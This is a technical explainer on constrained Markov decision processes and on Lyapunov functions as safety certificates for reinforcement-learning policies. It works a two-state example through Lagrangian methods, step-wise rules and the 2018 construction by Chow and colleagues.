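# Lyapunov functions as certificates of safety for policies in constrained Markov decision processes

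## Markov decision processes with a limit on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which an agent minimizes one expected cost while keeping a second, which measures harm, at or below a fixed limit. For example, a robot crossing a cluttered room might minimize the fuel it uses while keeping the average collision damage per trip within the limit its owner accepts. Control theorists worked with CMDPs long before researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error) adopted them to express safety requirements.

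The limit applies to a whole run, which makes it hard to enforce one decision at a time. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) addressed this with a Lyapunov function, which control theorists use to prove that a system is stable. Their function replaces the single limit with one inequality per state, and any policy that satisfies every inequality stays within the limit. The best safe policy may not satisfy them all, depending on how the function is built.

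### States, actions and two costs

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(x'|x,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $x'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, and it does not depend on earlier states or actions. A stationary policy $\pi(a|x)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities are the same at every time step. The policy is deterministic if one action in each state has probability one, and randomised otherwise.

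Each step carries a task cost $c(x,a)$, which the agent wants to minimise, and a constraint cost $d(x,a)$, which measures harm and is never negative. (Chow and colleagues let $d$ depend on the state alone. The definitions work just as well when it depends on the action too, and the example below needs that.)

A run begins in a start state $x_0$ and stops at an end state, where neither cost accrues. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some fixed number of steps $\bar T$, which they justify by pointing out that most experiments impose time-outs. Strictly, a time-out fits the model only if the state includes a step counter. If there is no such bound, a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ can be used instead. A cost $t$ steps ahead is then multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so even an endless run has a finite total.

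Let $C_\pi(x)$ and $D_\pi(x)$ be the expected total task cost and expected total constraint cost when the agent starts in state $x$ and follows policy $\pi$ until the episode ends. The function $D_\pi$ is the policy's constraint value function.

A problem with two states is enough to show most of what follows.

| State | Action | Task cost $c$ | Constraint cost $d$ | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | detour | 2 | 0 | $x_1$ or the end, probability 1/2 each |
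| $x_0$ | shortcut | 0 | 1 | $x_1$ or the end, probability 1/2 each |
| $x_1$ | detour | 1 | 0 | the end |
| $x_1$ | shortcut | 0 | 1 | the end |

Every run lasts one or two steps, so $\bar T = 2$. Two numbers describe any stationary policy here: the probability $p$ of the shortcut at $x_0$ and the probability $q$ of the shortcut at $x_1$. Since the agent reaches $x_1$ only half the time,

$$C = 2(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad D = p + \tfrac{1}{2}q.$$

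### The Bellman operator

To compute such totals without listing every possible run, one works a single step at a time. For a policy $\pi$ and any per-step cost $h$ (either $c$ or $d$, or a mixture), the Bellman operator $T_{\pi,h}$ turns a function $V$ on the states into a new one:

$$T_{\pi,h}[V](x) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\Big[h(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big].$$

This is the expected cost of one step plus the expected value of $V$ at the next state. At the end state, $V$ is zero and stays zero.

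The operator is monotone, meaning that if $V(x) \le W(x)$ in every state, then $T_{\pi,h}[V](x) \le T_{\pi,h}[W](x)$ in every state. This holds because $V$ and $W$ appear in the formula only in averages with non-negative weights, and raising values in such an average cannot lower it.

Applying $T_{\pi,h}$ repeatedly to any starting guess $V$ also gives the value function. After $k$ applications, the result is the expected cost of the first $k$ steps plus the expected value of $V$ at the state the agent has reached. After $\bar T$ steps the agent has reached the end, where $V$ is zero, so only the expected total cost remains. In the two-state example, suppose the agent always takes the shortcut and the starting guess is 10 in both states. Applying $T_{\pi,d}$ once gives 6 at $x_0$ and 1 at $x_1$. Applying it again gives 1.5 and 1, which are the values of $D_\pi$.

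With a discount factor, the guess never vanishes completely, but its weight after $k$ rounds is only $\gamma^k$. Some processes have neither a discount nor a fixed bound, but the agent is still sure to stop eventually. For these, *An analysis of transient Markov decision processes* uses a weighted maximum error, which multiplies each state's error by a weight chosen for that state. Measured this way, the gap between two functions shrinks by a fixed factor with every application, even where the plain maximum error would not.

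### The constrained problem and its solution

Solving the CMDP means finding the policy that minimises $C_\pi(x_0)$ subject to $D_\pi(x_0) \le d_0$, where $d_0$ is the safety limit. A policy is safe if it satisfies this constraint. In the two-state example, $d_0 = 1$.

"Safe" here means that the average harm over runs is within the limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that a limit on expected cumulative cost is weaker than a rule that must hold at every time step, and that it also differs from a limit on the probability of ever entering a dangerous state. With $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$, the example has $D = 1$, which is safe by definition, but in a quarter of runs the agent takes both shortcuts and does two units of harm.

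The cautious baseline $p = q = 0$ has task cost $C = 2.5$ and expected harm $D = 0$. Taking both shortcuts reduces $C$ to 0 but raises $D$ to 1.5, which is over the limit. The best policy in between depends on how much task cost each shortcut saves per unit of expected harm. The shortcut at $x_0$ saves 2 per unit. The shortcut at $x_1$ adds 0.5 to $D$ and takes 0.5 off $C$, so it saves 1 per unit. The harm allowance should therefore go to $x_0$ first, and $x_0$ uses all of it. The safe optimum is $p = 1$, $q = 0$, with $C = 0.5$ and $D = 1$.

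An agent cannot do better by using a rule that remembers the past. Chow and colleagues cite a theorem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes that, if any safe policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, explains why this holds in the discounted case, and the same argument works here. For any policy, let $\rho(x,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. Both $C$ and $D$ are sums of these counts times the per-step costs, so two policies with the same counts have the same totals. Consider the stationary policy that chooses $a$ in $x$ with probability $\rho(x,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(x,a')$. Its counts satisfy the same balance of arrivals and departures at every state as the original policy's counts. That balance has only one solution, so the two policies have the same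 counts and therefore the same totals.

Take an agent that tosses a fair coin at $x_0$ and then, if it reaches $x_1$, takes the shortcut there only if it took the detour before. Its totals are $C = 1.25$ and $D = 0.75$, and the forgetful policy $p = q = 1/2$ has the same two totals. (Because the totals are linear in the counts, a linear program solves a small CMDP exactly when the transition probabilities are known.)

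Randomising, however, can be necessary. If the limit in the example is raised to 1.25, the optimum becomes $p = 1$, $q = 1/2$, with a cost of 0.25, while the best safe deterministic policy still has a cost of 0.5. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that in discounted problems with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. With a single limit, this means randomising between two actions in at most one state. Requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem harder to solve as well as raise the cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

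### Why safe policies cannot be chosen state by state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one can improve a policy locally by fixing the values of the next states, choosing the best action in each state separately, and repeating. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) observes that this still works under constraints if each state has its own set of permitted action probabilities, independent of the others. A limit on total expected harm does not meet this condition, because the action probabilities it permits in one state depend on those chosen in other states.

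In the example the limit is $p + q/2 \le 1$, so how much risk the agent may take at $x_1$ depends on how much it takes at $x_0$. The policies $(p,q) = (1, 0)$ and $(1/2, 1)$ are both safe, but using the first policy's rule at $x_0$ and the second's at $x_1$ gives $(1,1)$, which breaks the limit. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) reports the same difficulty for upper bounds on the probability of being in each state: the rules allowed in one state depend on the rules used in others, so the usual method of working backwards from the last step fails, and even finding one policy that meets the bounds can be hard.

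Because of this coupling, the optimal action at $x_1$ depends on where the agent started. An agent that started at $x_1$ with a limit of 1 would take the shortcut, for a cost of zero, but one that starts at $x_0$ and reaches $x_1$ under the optimal policy must take the detour. Haviv illustrated this kind of conflict in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) with a problem whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it leads to.

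Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his case, in which the long-run share of time in bad states may not exceed 0.125. From the start, the agent moves with probability one half to a region where that share is 0.2, and otherwise to a state $y$ with a choice of two actions. The action with the higher reward at $y$ leads to a share of 0.1. This meets the limit for an agent starting at $y$, but from the true start the average is $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, which exceeds it. They answer that Bellman's principle still holds if the limit is adjusted along the way. The bad region already contributes 0.1 to the average, so the limit that applies at $y$ is 0.05, and under that limit the action with the lower reward is the best one.

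This will not satisfy everyone, and Chong and colleagues suspect that it would not satisfy Haviv. An agent at $y$ knows it has escaped the bad region, yet the limit forbids the better action because of harm the agent can no longer do. This is a fair objection to expected-total limits in general. In practice, though, the adjusted limit supplies the information that a state-by-state method lacks, because someone has to decide how much of $d_0$ each state may use, and the right division depends on the optimal policy being sought.

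### Putting a price on harm

The most common way to avoid that division is the Lagrangian method. It drops the limit and charges for harm at a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, so that the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; C_\pi(x_0) + \lambda\,\big(D_\pi(x_0) - d_0\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary Markov decision process with per-step cost $c + \lambda d$, and standard methods solve it state by state. The algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it if the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it if the policy is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation". Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that there is no duality gap for processes that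 are sure to stop, so the best $\lambda$ recovers the true optimal cost.

The Lagrangian method can follow unsafe policies before it converges. In the two-state example, if $\lambda$ starts at 0, harm carries no penalty, so the agent takes both shortcuts and exceeds the limit by 0.5. If each round adds a tenth of the excess to $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 per round, and the agent follows an unsafe policy for twenty rounds before $\lambda$ reaches 1 and the shortcut at $x_1$ is no longer worthwhile. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, the method gives the true optimum. Above 2 it gives the baseline, which is safe but raises the objective being minimized to five times its optimal value. The twenty unsafe rounds are harmless in a simulation, but Chow and colleagues object that a learning agent often has to carry out its intermediate policies in order to learn, and the Lagrangian method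 guarantees safety only once it has converged.

The individual policies can keep oscillating even when their average converges. With the limit at 1.25, the correct multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions at $x_1$. The agent always takes the shortcut there when $\lambda$ is just below 1 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is just above 1, so the multiplier moves back and forth across 1. The average over rounds meets the limit, with $D = 1.25$, but half of the individual policies exceed it, with $D = 1.5$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes much of the earlier theory because its guarantees concern averages, which hide these oscillations. Knowing the correct multiplier in advance does not help, because at $\lambda = 1$ every value of $q$ is equally good for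 the Lagrangian problem, including the unsafe $q = 1$, so the multiplier does not identify $q = 1/2$ as the right choice.

Measurements from neural-network training support the same conclusion. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports how often training violated the constraint on four simulated car tasks. With the classical update of the Lagrange multiplier, the violation rate was between 47 and 90 percent. A more responsive update, borrowed from control engineering, reduced it to between 21 and 50 percent, with a spread of 13 to 22 percentage points around each of those figures. Estimation errors in the networks presumably account for some of the violations.

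Ding and colleagues improve on guarantees about averages by proving that, for two modified versions of the method, the policies themselves converge to an optimal one at a known rate. They also prove that a slightly stricter limit can make the last policy fully safe. This safety guarantee covers only the final policy, but an agent that learns on real equipment also has to run the earlier ones.

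## Lyapunov functions and local safety rules before 2018

A safety test for each new policy is much easier to use if it involves checking only one step ahead. Control theory has had such a test since the 1890s, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov studied whether moving systems settle down.

### Lyapunov's method

A Lyapunov function $L$ gives each state of a system a number that goes down as the system moves. The number may be a physical energy or something more abstract, such as the distance from a desired position. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) introduces the idea with a ball rolling across a level floor. The ball loses kinetic energy to friction for as long as it moves, so it must eventually stop, even if nobody can predict where.

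The equations of motion give the rate of change of $L$ in each state, so one can check that $L$ goes down without solving the equations to trace whole trajectories. This check is still enough to draw conclusions about whole trajectories. If $L$ never rises, a system that starts where $L = 5$ can never reach a state where $L = 6$. If $L$ also falls by at least some fixed amount per step outside a target region, and cannot fall below zero, the system must reach the target.

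Control engineers use a related tool, the barrier function, to keep a system out of dangerous states. Kushwaha and Biron explain that Lyapunov functions usually certify stability, while barrier functions, whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, certify that the system never leaves the safe set. Both certificates describe where the system goes, but the relevant results for limiting expected harm, which is summed along the way, come from probability theory.

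### The bound on expected total cost

In a random process, $L$ can rise by chance even if it tends to fall, so the check must use its expected next value. *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes* (Foster, 1953) gave criteria for whether a Markov chain (a Markov decision process with the policy fixed) keeps returning to its states or may leave them for good. The drift condition named after Foster requires a non-negative $L$ whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount per step outside some finite set of states. If the expected next value of $L$ is also finite inside that set, the chain returns to the set in finite expected time.

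At each step in an example queue, a customer arrives with probability 0.3, one leaves with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing changes. While anyone is waiting, the expected length falls by 0.2 per step. A queue of $n$ people therefore takes $5n$ steps on average to empty.

The same reasoning works for any non-negative cost. Let $f(x)$ be the cost of one step from state $x$, let $X_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, and suppose that a non-negative function $L$ satisfies

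$$f(x) + \mathbb{E}[L(X_1)\mid X_0=x] \le L(x)$$

in every state. $L(x)$ then works like a budget. It has to cover the cost of the current step and, on average, the budget of the next state. Applying the inequality again to $L(X_1)$, then to $L(X_2)$, and so on for $n$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} f(X_t)\,\Big|\,X_0=x\Big] + \mathbb{E}[L(X_n)\mid X_0=x] \le L(x).$$

Since $L$ is never negative, dropping the second term leaves a valid inequality. It holds for every $n$, so $L(x)$ is an upper bound on the expected total cost from $x$. In the language of probability, the cost so far plus $L(X_t)$ is a non-negative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given its past, never exceeds its present value. (For the queue, let each step cost 1 until the queue is empty and set $L = 5n$. The inequality then holds with equality.)

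Glynn and Zeevi (2008), in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, prove a version of this bound that also covers continuous time. They describe it as well known and cite Meyn and Tweedie's 1993 book on Markov chains. They focus on long-run averages. If the inequality holds only after a constant $c$ is added to the right-hand side, the average cost per step in the steady state is at most $c$.

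$L$ also has to be non-negative. Consider a chain that moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on forever, at a cost of 1 per step. The function $L(x) = -x$ satisfies the inequality everywhere, and $L(0) = 0$, but the total cost is infinite.

For a fixed policy $\pi$ and the constraint cost $d$, the inequality becomes $T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \le L(x)$, which implies $D_\pi(x) \le L(x)$. If $L(x_0) \le d_0$ also holds, the policy is safe. In the two-state example, let $p = q = 1/2$, $L(x_0) = 1$ and $L(x_1) = 1/2$. At $x_1$ the expected harm is $1/2$, which equals $L(x_1)$. At $x_0$ the expected harm of the step plus the expected next value of $L$ is $1/2 + 1/4$, which is below $L(x_0) = 1$. The policy therefore meets the limit of 1, and we don't need to compute its true total of 0.75 to show this.

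### Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adopted the older use of Lyapunov functions, which concerns reaching a target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) combined learning with Lyapunov-based control for problems in which an agent must reach a target at minimum cost. Perkins and Barto then developed the idea into a general design method. An engineer finds a suitable $L$ by hand, then allows the agent to take only actions that decrease $L$. The guarantee holds whichever of these actions the agent chooses, so the agent may learn by any algorithm or act at random.

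Their basic theorem assumes that $L$ is positive outside a target set and that every available action either enters the target or reduces $L$ by at least $\Delta$. The agent therefore reaches the target from any state $x$ within $L(x)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, because otherwise $L$ would fall to zero or below outside the target.

A second theorem covers systems in which no action is certain to reduce $L$. It assumes an upper bound on $L$ and a minimum probability of descent at each step. Suppose $L$ never exceeds $3\Delta$ and each step reduces it by $\Delta$ with probability at least 1/2. Three reductions in a row are enough to reach the target, and they occur in any block of three steps with probability at least 1/8. The probability of still being outside the target after $m$ blocks is at most $(7/8)^m$, so the agent eventually reaches the target with probability one, though no fixed number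 of steps guarantees this.

Perkins and Barto tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, where its mechanical energy is 2. Perkins and Barto set $L$ to 2 minus the energy and gave the agent two controllers, one stronger than the other. Both push in the direction of motion, so they always add energy. In 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials each, this agent reached the top in every trial, and its slowest test took 35.2 seconds. Another agent had the same two controllers plus two that push steadily in one direction, whether or not this adds energy. It failed to reach the top within the time limit in 4 percent of its first ten tests.

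By the end of training, however, the restricted agent needed 21.0 seconds on average and the freer one 19.8. The motor adds energy at a rate equal to its torque times the pendulum's speed, so it adds very little near the end of each swing, when the pendulum is almost still. Pushing against the motion there turns the pendulum around quickly and saves time overall, but it briefly lowers the energy and raises $L$, so the rule forbids it. An agent with no Lyapunov-based controllers finished at 18.7 seconds, although only half of its first ten tests succeeded. Part of its final lead came from being allowed to use the motor during the last swing to the top, which the others were not. Being 1.2 seconds slower seems acceptable in exchange for reliability on a pendulum, but it shows that a valid Lyapunov function can exclude the best policies.

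Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, applied Lyapunov functions to an agent that learns with a model of its surroundings. Chow and colleagues summarise the aim as guaranteeing that the agent could re-enter a region of attraction while exploring. A region of attraction is a set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its resting point. Lyapunov functions can identify such a region. If $L$ falls everywhere in the region where $L \le k$, except at the resting point, a system that starts in that region cannot leave it. The method uses the model's predictions to check that $L$ falls, so the guarantee also depends on how accurate those predictions are.

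Perkins and Barto's theorems concern whether an agent reaches a set of states and stays there, and Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee concerns whether it can return. Neither limits the expected harm done on the way, as a CMDP requires. In the two-state example, let $L$ be the largest number of steps left, which is 2 at $x_0$ and 1 at $x_1$. Every action reduces $L$ by at least 1, so Perkins and Barto's basic theorem applies to every policy, including the one that always takes the shortcut and breaks the limit with $D = 1.5$. Multiplying the number of steps by the largest possible harm per step bounds the total harm, but the bound here is 2, which is too high to certify any policy.

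### An equal allowance for every step

Researchers working on CMDPs had meanwhile found ways to make the limit local without naming a Lyapunov function. The simplest divides the limit equally among the steps. Chow and colleagues trace this step-wise rule to El Chamie, Yu and Açıkmeşe (2016), in *Convex Synthesis of Randomized Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with Density Safety Upper Bound Constraints*. When the harm depends on the action, the rule is

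$$\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,d(x,a) \le \frac{d_0}{\bar T} \quad\text{in every state } x.$$

A run lasts at most $\bar T$ steps and each step adds at most $d_0/\bar T$ to the expected harm, so the total is at most $d_0$. (Chow and colleagues attach harm to states, so their version limits the expected harm at the next state and assumes that the start state is harmless.) Whether a policy obeys the rule in a given state depends only on how it acts in that state, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the best policy that obeys the rule.

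In the two-state example, $d_0 = 1$ and $\bar T = 2$, so expected harm is limited to $1/2$ per step. This gives $p \le 1/2$ and $q \le 1/2$. The best choice under these limits is $p = q = 1/2$, with task cost $C = 1.25$, compared with an optimum of 0.5.

The excess of 0.75 has two causes. Half the runs end after one step, but the rule reserves an allowance for a second step in all of them, so a quarter of the limit goes unused. Dividing the limit by the average run length of 1.5 instead would allow $2/3$ of a unit of harm per step, which would use the whole limit and lower the cost to about 0.83. The average length is the same for every policy in this example, but in general it depends on the policy, so one cannot just divide by it. The remaining excess, about 0.33, comes from giving both states the same allowance even though each unit of harm saves twice as much task cost at $x_0$ as at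 the other state.

More of the limit goes unused when the time-out is much longer than a typical run. Chow and colleagues later used a 25-by-25 grid with a limit of 5 expected obstacle hits and a time-out of 200 steps, which gives a step-wise allowance of 0.025 hits per step. A direct trip takes at most 48 moves, so it could use no more than 1.2 of the 5 permitted hits.

The rule can also exclude every policy. If the detour at $x_1$ did 0.6 units of harm, both actions there would exceed the allowance of 0.5. Yet taking the detour in both states would do only 0.3 units of expected harm, well within the limit.

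### Clipping the total at the limit

In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) give the example of a hungry donkey midway between two plates of food. While it eats from one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The donkey should lose as little food to theft as possible, provided it eats enough to live. They compare policies first by the expected discounted amount eaten, ignoring anything above the survival threshold $R$, and use thefts only to break ties.

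The difficulty is that one cannot compute the clipped total a step at a time, because clipping discards information about how much each later state has to spare. Gábor and colleagues therefore clip at every step instead. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $x$, with $r(x,a)$ the amount eaten in that step and $\gamma$ the discount factor, their calculation reduces to

$$v(x) = \min\Big\{R,\; r(x,a) + \gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,v(x')\Big\}.$$

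The result never exceeds the true clipped total, so a policy with $v = R$ at the start meets the threshold. They acknowledge that the approximation may exclude the optimal solutions.

In a worse case, no policy passes the test. Since $v$ is at most $R$ everywhere, a donkey that starts between the plates and eats nothing in its first step has $v \le \gamma R$, so it fails the test however much it eats later. Gábor and colleagues ran their experiments on tic-tac-toe, with winning as the first criterion and finishing quickly as the second, and did not test the method on a constrained problem. They revised the paper in 2004 after a reader found a problem with how it turned constrained problems into unconstrained ones.

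Chow and colleagues adapt the method to costs by preventing the estimated harm from falling below the limit:

$$V(x) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\max\Big\{d_0,\; d(x,a) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big\},$$

with $V = 0$ at the end state. Taking the maximum can only raise the right-hand side, so $T_{\pi,d}[V](x) \le V(x)$. This is the inequality from the cost bound, and any policy with $V(x_0) \le d_0$ is therefore safe. The method makes $V$ as small as possible and then chooses the policy with the lowest task cost among those that tie. (Chow and colleagues call it the super-martingale surrogate, although the inequality they cite for that name runs in the opposite direction to the usual definition.)

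In the two-state example, $V(x_1) = 1$ whatever the agent does there, because the calculation raises the value of even a harmless detour to the limit. At $x_0$, the detour then scores $\max\{1, 1/2\} = 1$ and the shortcut scores $\max\{1, 1 + 1/2\} = 1.5$. Only policies with $p = 0$ pass the test, and the best of them takes the shortcut at $x_1$, at a cost of 2.

| Policy | $p$ | $q$ | Task cost $C$ | Expected harm $D$ |
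|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious baseline | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Clipped surrogate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Step-wise rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Safe optimum | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both rules were similarly cautious in the 2018 grid tests, where their policies were safe but hardly better than the starting policy.

### The missing construction

The step-wise rule also corresponds to a Lyapunov function, equal to the allowance per step times the number of steps left. In the example, this gives $L(x_0) = 1$ and $L(x_1) = 1/2$. Checking $T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \le L(x)$ with this function is less restrictive than applying the rule. The condition at $x_1$ is still $q \le 1/2$, but at $x_0$ it becomes $p + 1/4 \le 1$, because runs that end early leave part of their budget for the others. The agent can then choose $p = 3/4$ and $q = 1/2$, which reduces the cost from 1.25 to 0.75. Setting $L(x_1) = 0$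 instead would admit the optimum, but the inequality does not determine that choice.

Perkins and Barto based their Lyapunov function on the physics of a pendulum. A general CMDP provides no such starting point, and Chow and colleagues complained that earlier Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning were "hand-crafted", with no principles for designing them to guarantee an agent's performance. In 2018 the field still lacked a systematic way to construct $L$ from the decision problem and its limit $d_0$.

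## The 2018 construction: one inequality per state certifies a set of policies

Chow and colleagues start from a safe policy and look for a function $L$ that certifies both that policy and others as safe. When the transition probabilities are known, ordinary dynamic programming can find the policy with the least expected harm, ignoring the task cost. If that policy is within the limit, it can serve as the starting policy. If it breaks the limit, no policy is safe. An agent that must still learn the transition probabilities cannot do this calculation, so its safe starting policy has to be assumed.

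### Definitions

The starting policy is the baseline, $\pi_B$. A Lyapunov function for the baseline is a function $L$ on the states that is never negative, is zero at the end state, and satisfies

$$T_{\pi_B,d}[L](x) \le L(x) \ \text{ in every other state}, \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0.$$

The first condition is the budget inequality applied to the baseline, and the second keeps the budget at the start within the safety limit.

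Each Lyapunov function defines a certified set, which contains every stationary policy that satisfies the same inequality:

$$\mathcal{F}_L = \big\{\pi : T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \le L(x) \ \text{ in every state except the end}\big\}.$$

Chow and colleagues call the members of this set $L$-induced policies. A follow-up on robots with continuous movements, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), calls the inequalities Lyapunov constraints and points out that there is one for each state. The baseline belongs to $\mathcal{F}_L$ by definition, so the set always has at least one member. The proof of safety does not use the baseline in any other way.

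### Why every certified policy is safe

Let $\pi$ be any policy in $\mathcal{F}_L$, so that $T_{\pi,d}[L] \le L$ in every state. The Bellman operator is monotone, so applying it to both sides gives $T_{\pi,d}^2[L] \le T_{\pi,d}[L]$. Repeating this step produces a chain that never rises:

$$L(x) \;\ge\; T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \;\ge\; T_{\pi,d}^2[L](x) \;\ge\; \cdots \;\ge\; D_\pi(x).$$

Repeated application of $T_{\pi,d}$ converges to $D_\pi$ from any starting function, so the chain has limit $D_\pi$ and $D_\pi(x) \le L(x)$ in every state. At the start state, $D_\pi(x_0) \le L(x_0) \le d_0$, so the policy is safe.

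In the two-state example, take $L(x_0) = 1$, $L(x_1) = 1/2$, and a policy with $p = 3/4$ and $q = 0$. The first application of $T_{\pi,d}$ lowers the value at $x_1$ from $1/2$ to 0 and leaves the value at $x_0$ at $3/4 + 1/4 = 1$. The second application lowers the value at $x_0$ to $3/4$, which is the policy's true expected harm.

*SCPO* (2023), which proposes a different safe learning algorithm, restates this proof and derives a further bound from it. For any certified policy, any state $x$ and any time $t$,

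$$\Pr(X_t = x)\,L(x) \le d_0.$$

For instance, if $L(x)$ is ten times the limit, the agent is in state $x$ at any given time with probability at most one tenth.

Chow and colleagues show that the chain converges by using the fact that $T_{\pi,d}$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two functions closer together by a fixed factor. Safety needs only that $L$ is never negative, as in the earlier bound on total cost, and $D_\pi \le L$ then holds even if some runs never end.

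Computer scientists use the same rule to verify programs that make random choices. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019) calls it Park induction. If applying a suitable monotone operator to a function does not increase the function anywhere, then the function lies on or above the operator's least fixed point, which is the smallest function that the operator leaves unchanged. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) uses the rule to certify upper bounds of this kind for Markov decision processes.

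The word "least" matters when runs can go on forever. Suppose the agent could also wait at $x_1$ indefinitely without causing harm. For a policy that always waits there, $T_{\pi,d}$ leaves any value of $L(x_1)$ unchanged, so applying it repeatedly never lowers that value to the true harm of zero. The upper bound is still valid, though loose. The reverse inequality, $L \le T_{\pi,d}[L]$, would not establish a lower bound here, because $L(x_1) = 5$ satisfies it even though the true harm is zero.

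### The baseline's own harm as a Lyapunov function

The baseline's constraint value function $D_{\pi_B}$ is always available as a Lyapunov function. It is non-negative and zero at the end state, and $T_{\pi_B,d}$ leaves it unchanged, so the inequality holds with equality. At the initial state it is at most $d_0$ because the baseline is safe.

Kushwaha and Biron warn that the set of permitted policies in Lyapunov-based methods may be empty or numerically fragile. The set always contains the baseline if the calculations are exact, but it can be empty if $L$ is estimated, because an estimate that is too low in one state may exclude every action there.

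With $L = D_{\pi_B}$, however, the certified set can be very small. A policy belongs to it only if, in every state, following the policy for one step and the baseline afterwards does no more expected harm than following the baseline throughout. In the two-state example, the cautious baseline $p = q = 0$ does no harm from either state, so $D_{\pi_B}$ is zero everywhere and the baseline is the only certified policy. The whole limit of 1 goes unused. (Chow and colleagues enlarge $L$ with an auxiliary cost to make room for other policies.)

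### A linear condition on the action probabilities

To see what the inequality requires in a single state, define a score for each action:

$$Q_L(x,a) = d(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,L(x').$$

The score is the harm the action does now plus the average budget it requires afterwards. The Lyapunov constraint then becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,Q_L(x,a) \le L(x).$$

Once $L$ is fixed, the scores are known numbers and the constraint is linear in the action probabilities. The agent can still take an action whose score exceeds $L(x)$ if it does so rarely enough that the average score stays at or below $L(x)$.

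The original limit on $D_\pi(x_0)$ is generally not linear in these probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on earlier choices. Suppose that in the two-state example the detour at $x_0$ always ended the run. Expected harm would then be $p(1 + q/2)$, which contains the product of $p$ and $q$. It would be one unit for both $(1, 0)$ and $(2/3, 1)$, but about 1.04 units for the policy halfway between them, $(5/6, 1/2)$, which would break the limit. With $L$ fixed, the two constraints would be $p\,(1 + L(x_1)/2) \le L(x_0)$ and $q \le L(x_1)$, and any policy halfway between two certified policies would also satisfy them.

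The constraint at $x$ also does not involve action probabilities in other states. Let $\mathcal{F}_L(x)$ be the set of action probabilities that satisfy it. A policy belongs to $\mathcal{F}_L$ exactly when its action probabilities in each state $x$ belong to $\mathcal{F}_L(x)$, so one can choose from these sets separately for each state, and every combination is safe. The limit on total expected harm does not allow such separate choices, which is why combining two safe policies in the original example could produce the unsafe policy $(1,1)$.

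### Dynamic programming inside the certified set

Because the choices are separate, the usual state-by-state method works again. Chow and colleagues define a safe Bellman operator, which in each state picks the permitted action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost:

$$T_L[V](x) = \min_{\pi(\cdot|x)\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_L(x)} T_{\pi,c}[V](x),$$

with value zero at the end state. They define it for one particular $L$, but the same reasoning works for any Lyapunov function.

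Each minimisation is a small linear program with one unknown per action. On a 25-by-25 grid with four moves, one application of $T_L$ means solving about 625 programs with four unknowns each, whereas the linear program that solves the CMDP exactly has about 2,500 unknowns. Only the Lyapunov constraint and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one link the actions in a state, so some optimal solution mixes at most two actions. The resulting policy may randomise in many states, although a CMDP with a single limit has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

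The operator $T_L$ is monotone. If $V \le W$ in every state, then $T_{\pi,c}[V] \le T_{\pi,c}[W]$ for every permitted policy, and taking the minimum over the same set on both sides preserves the order.

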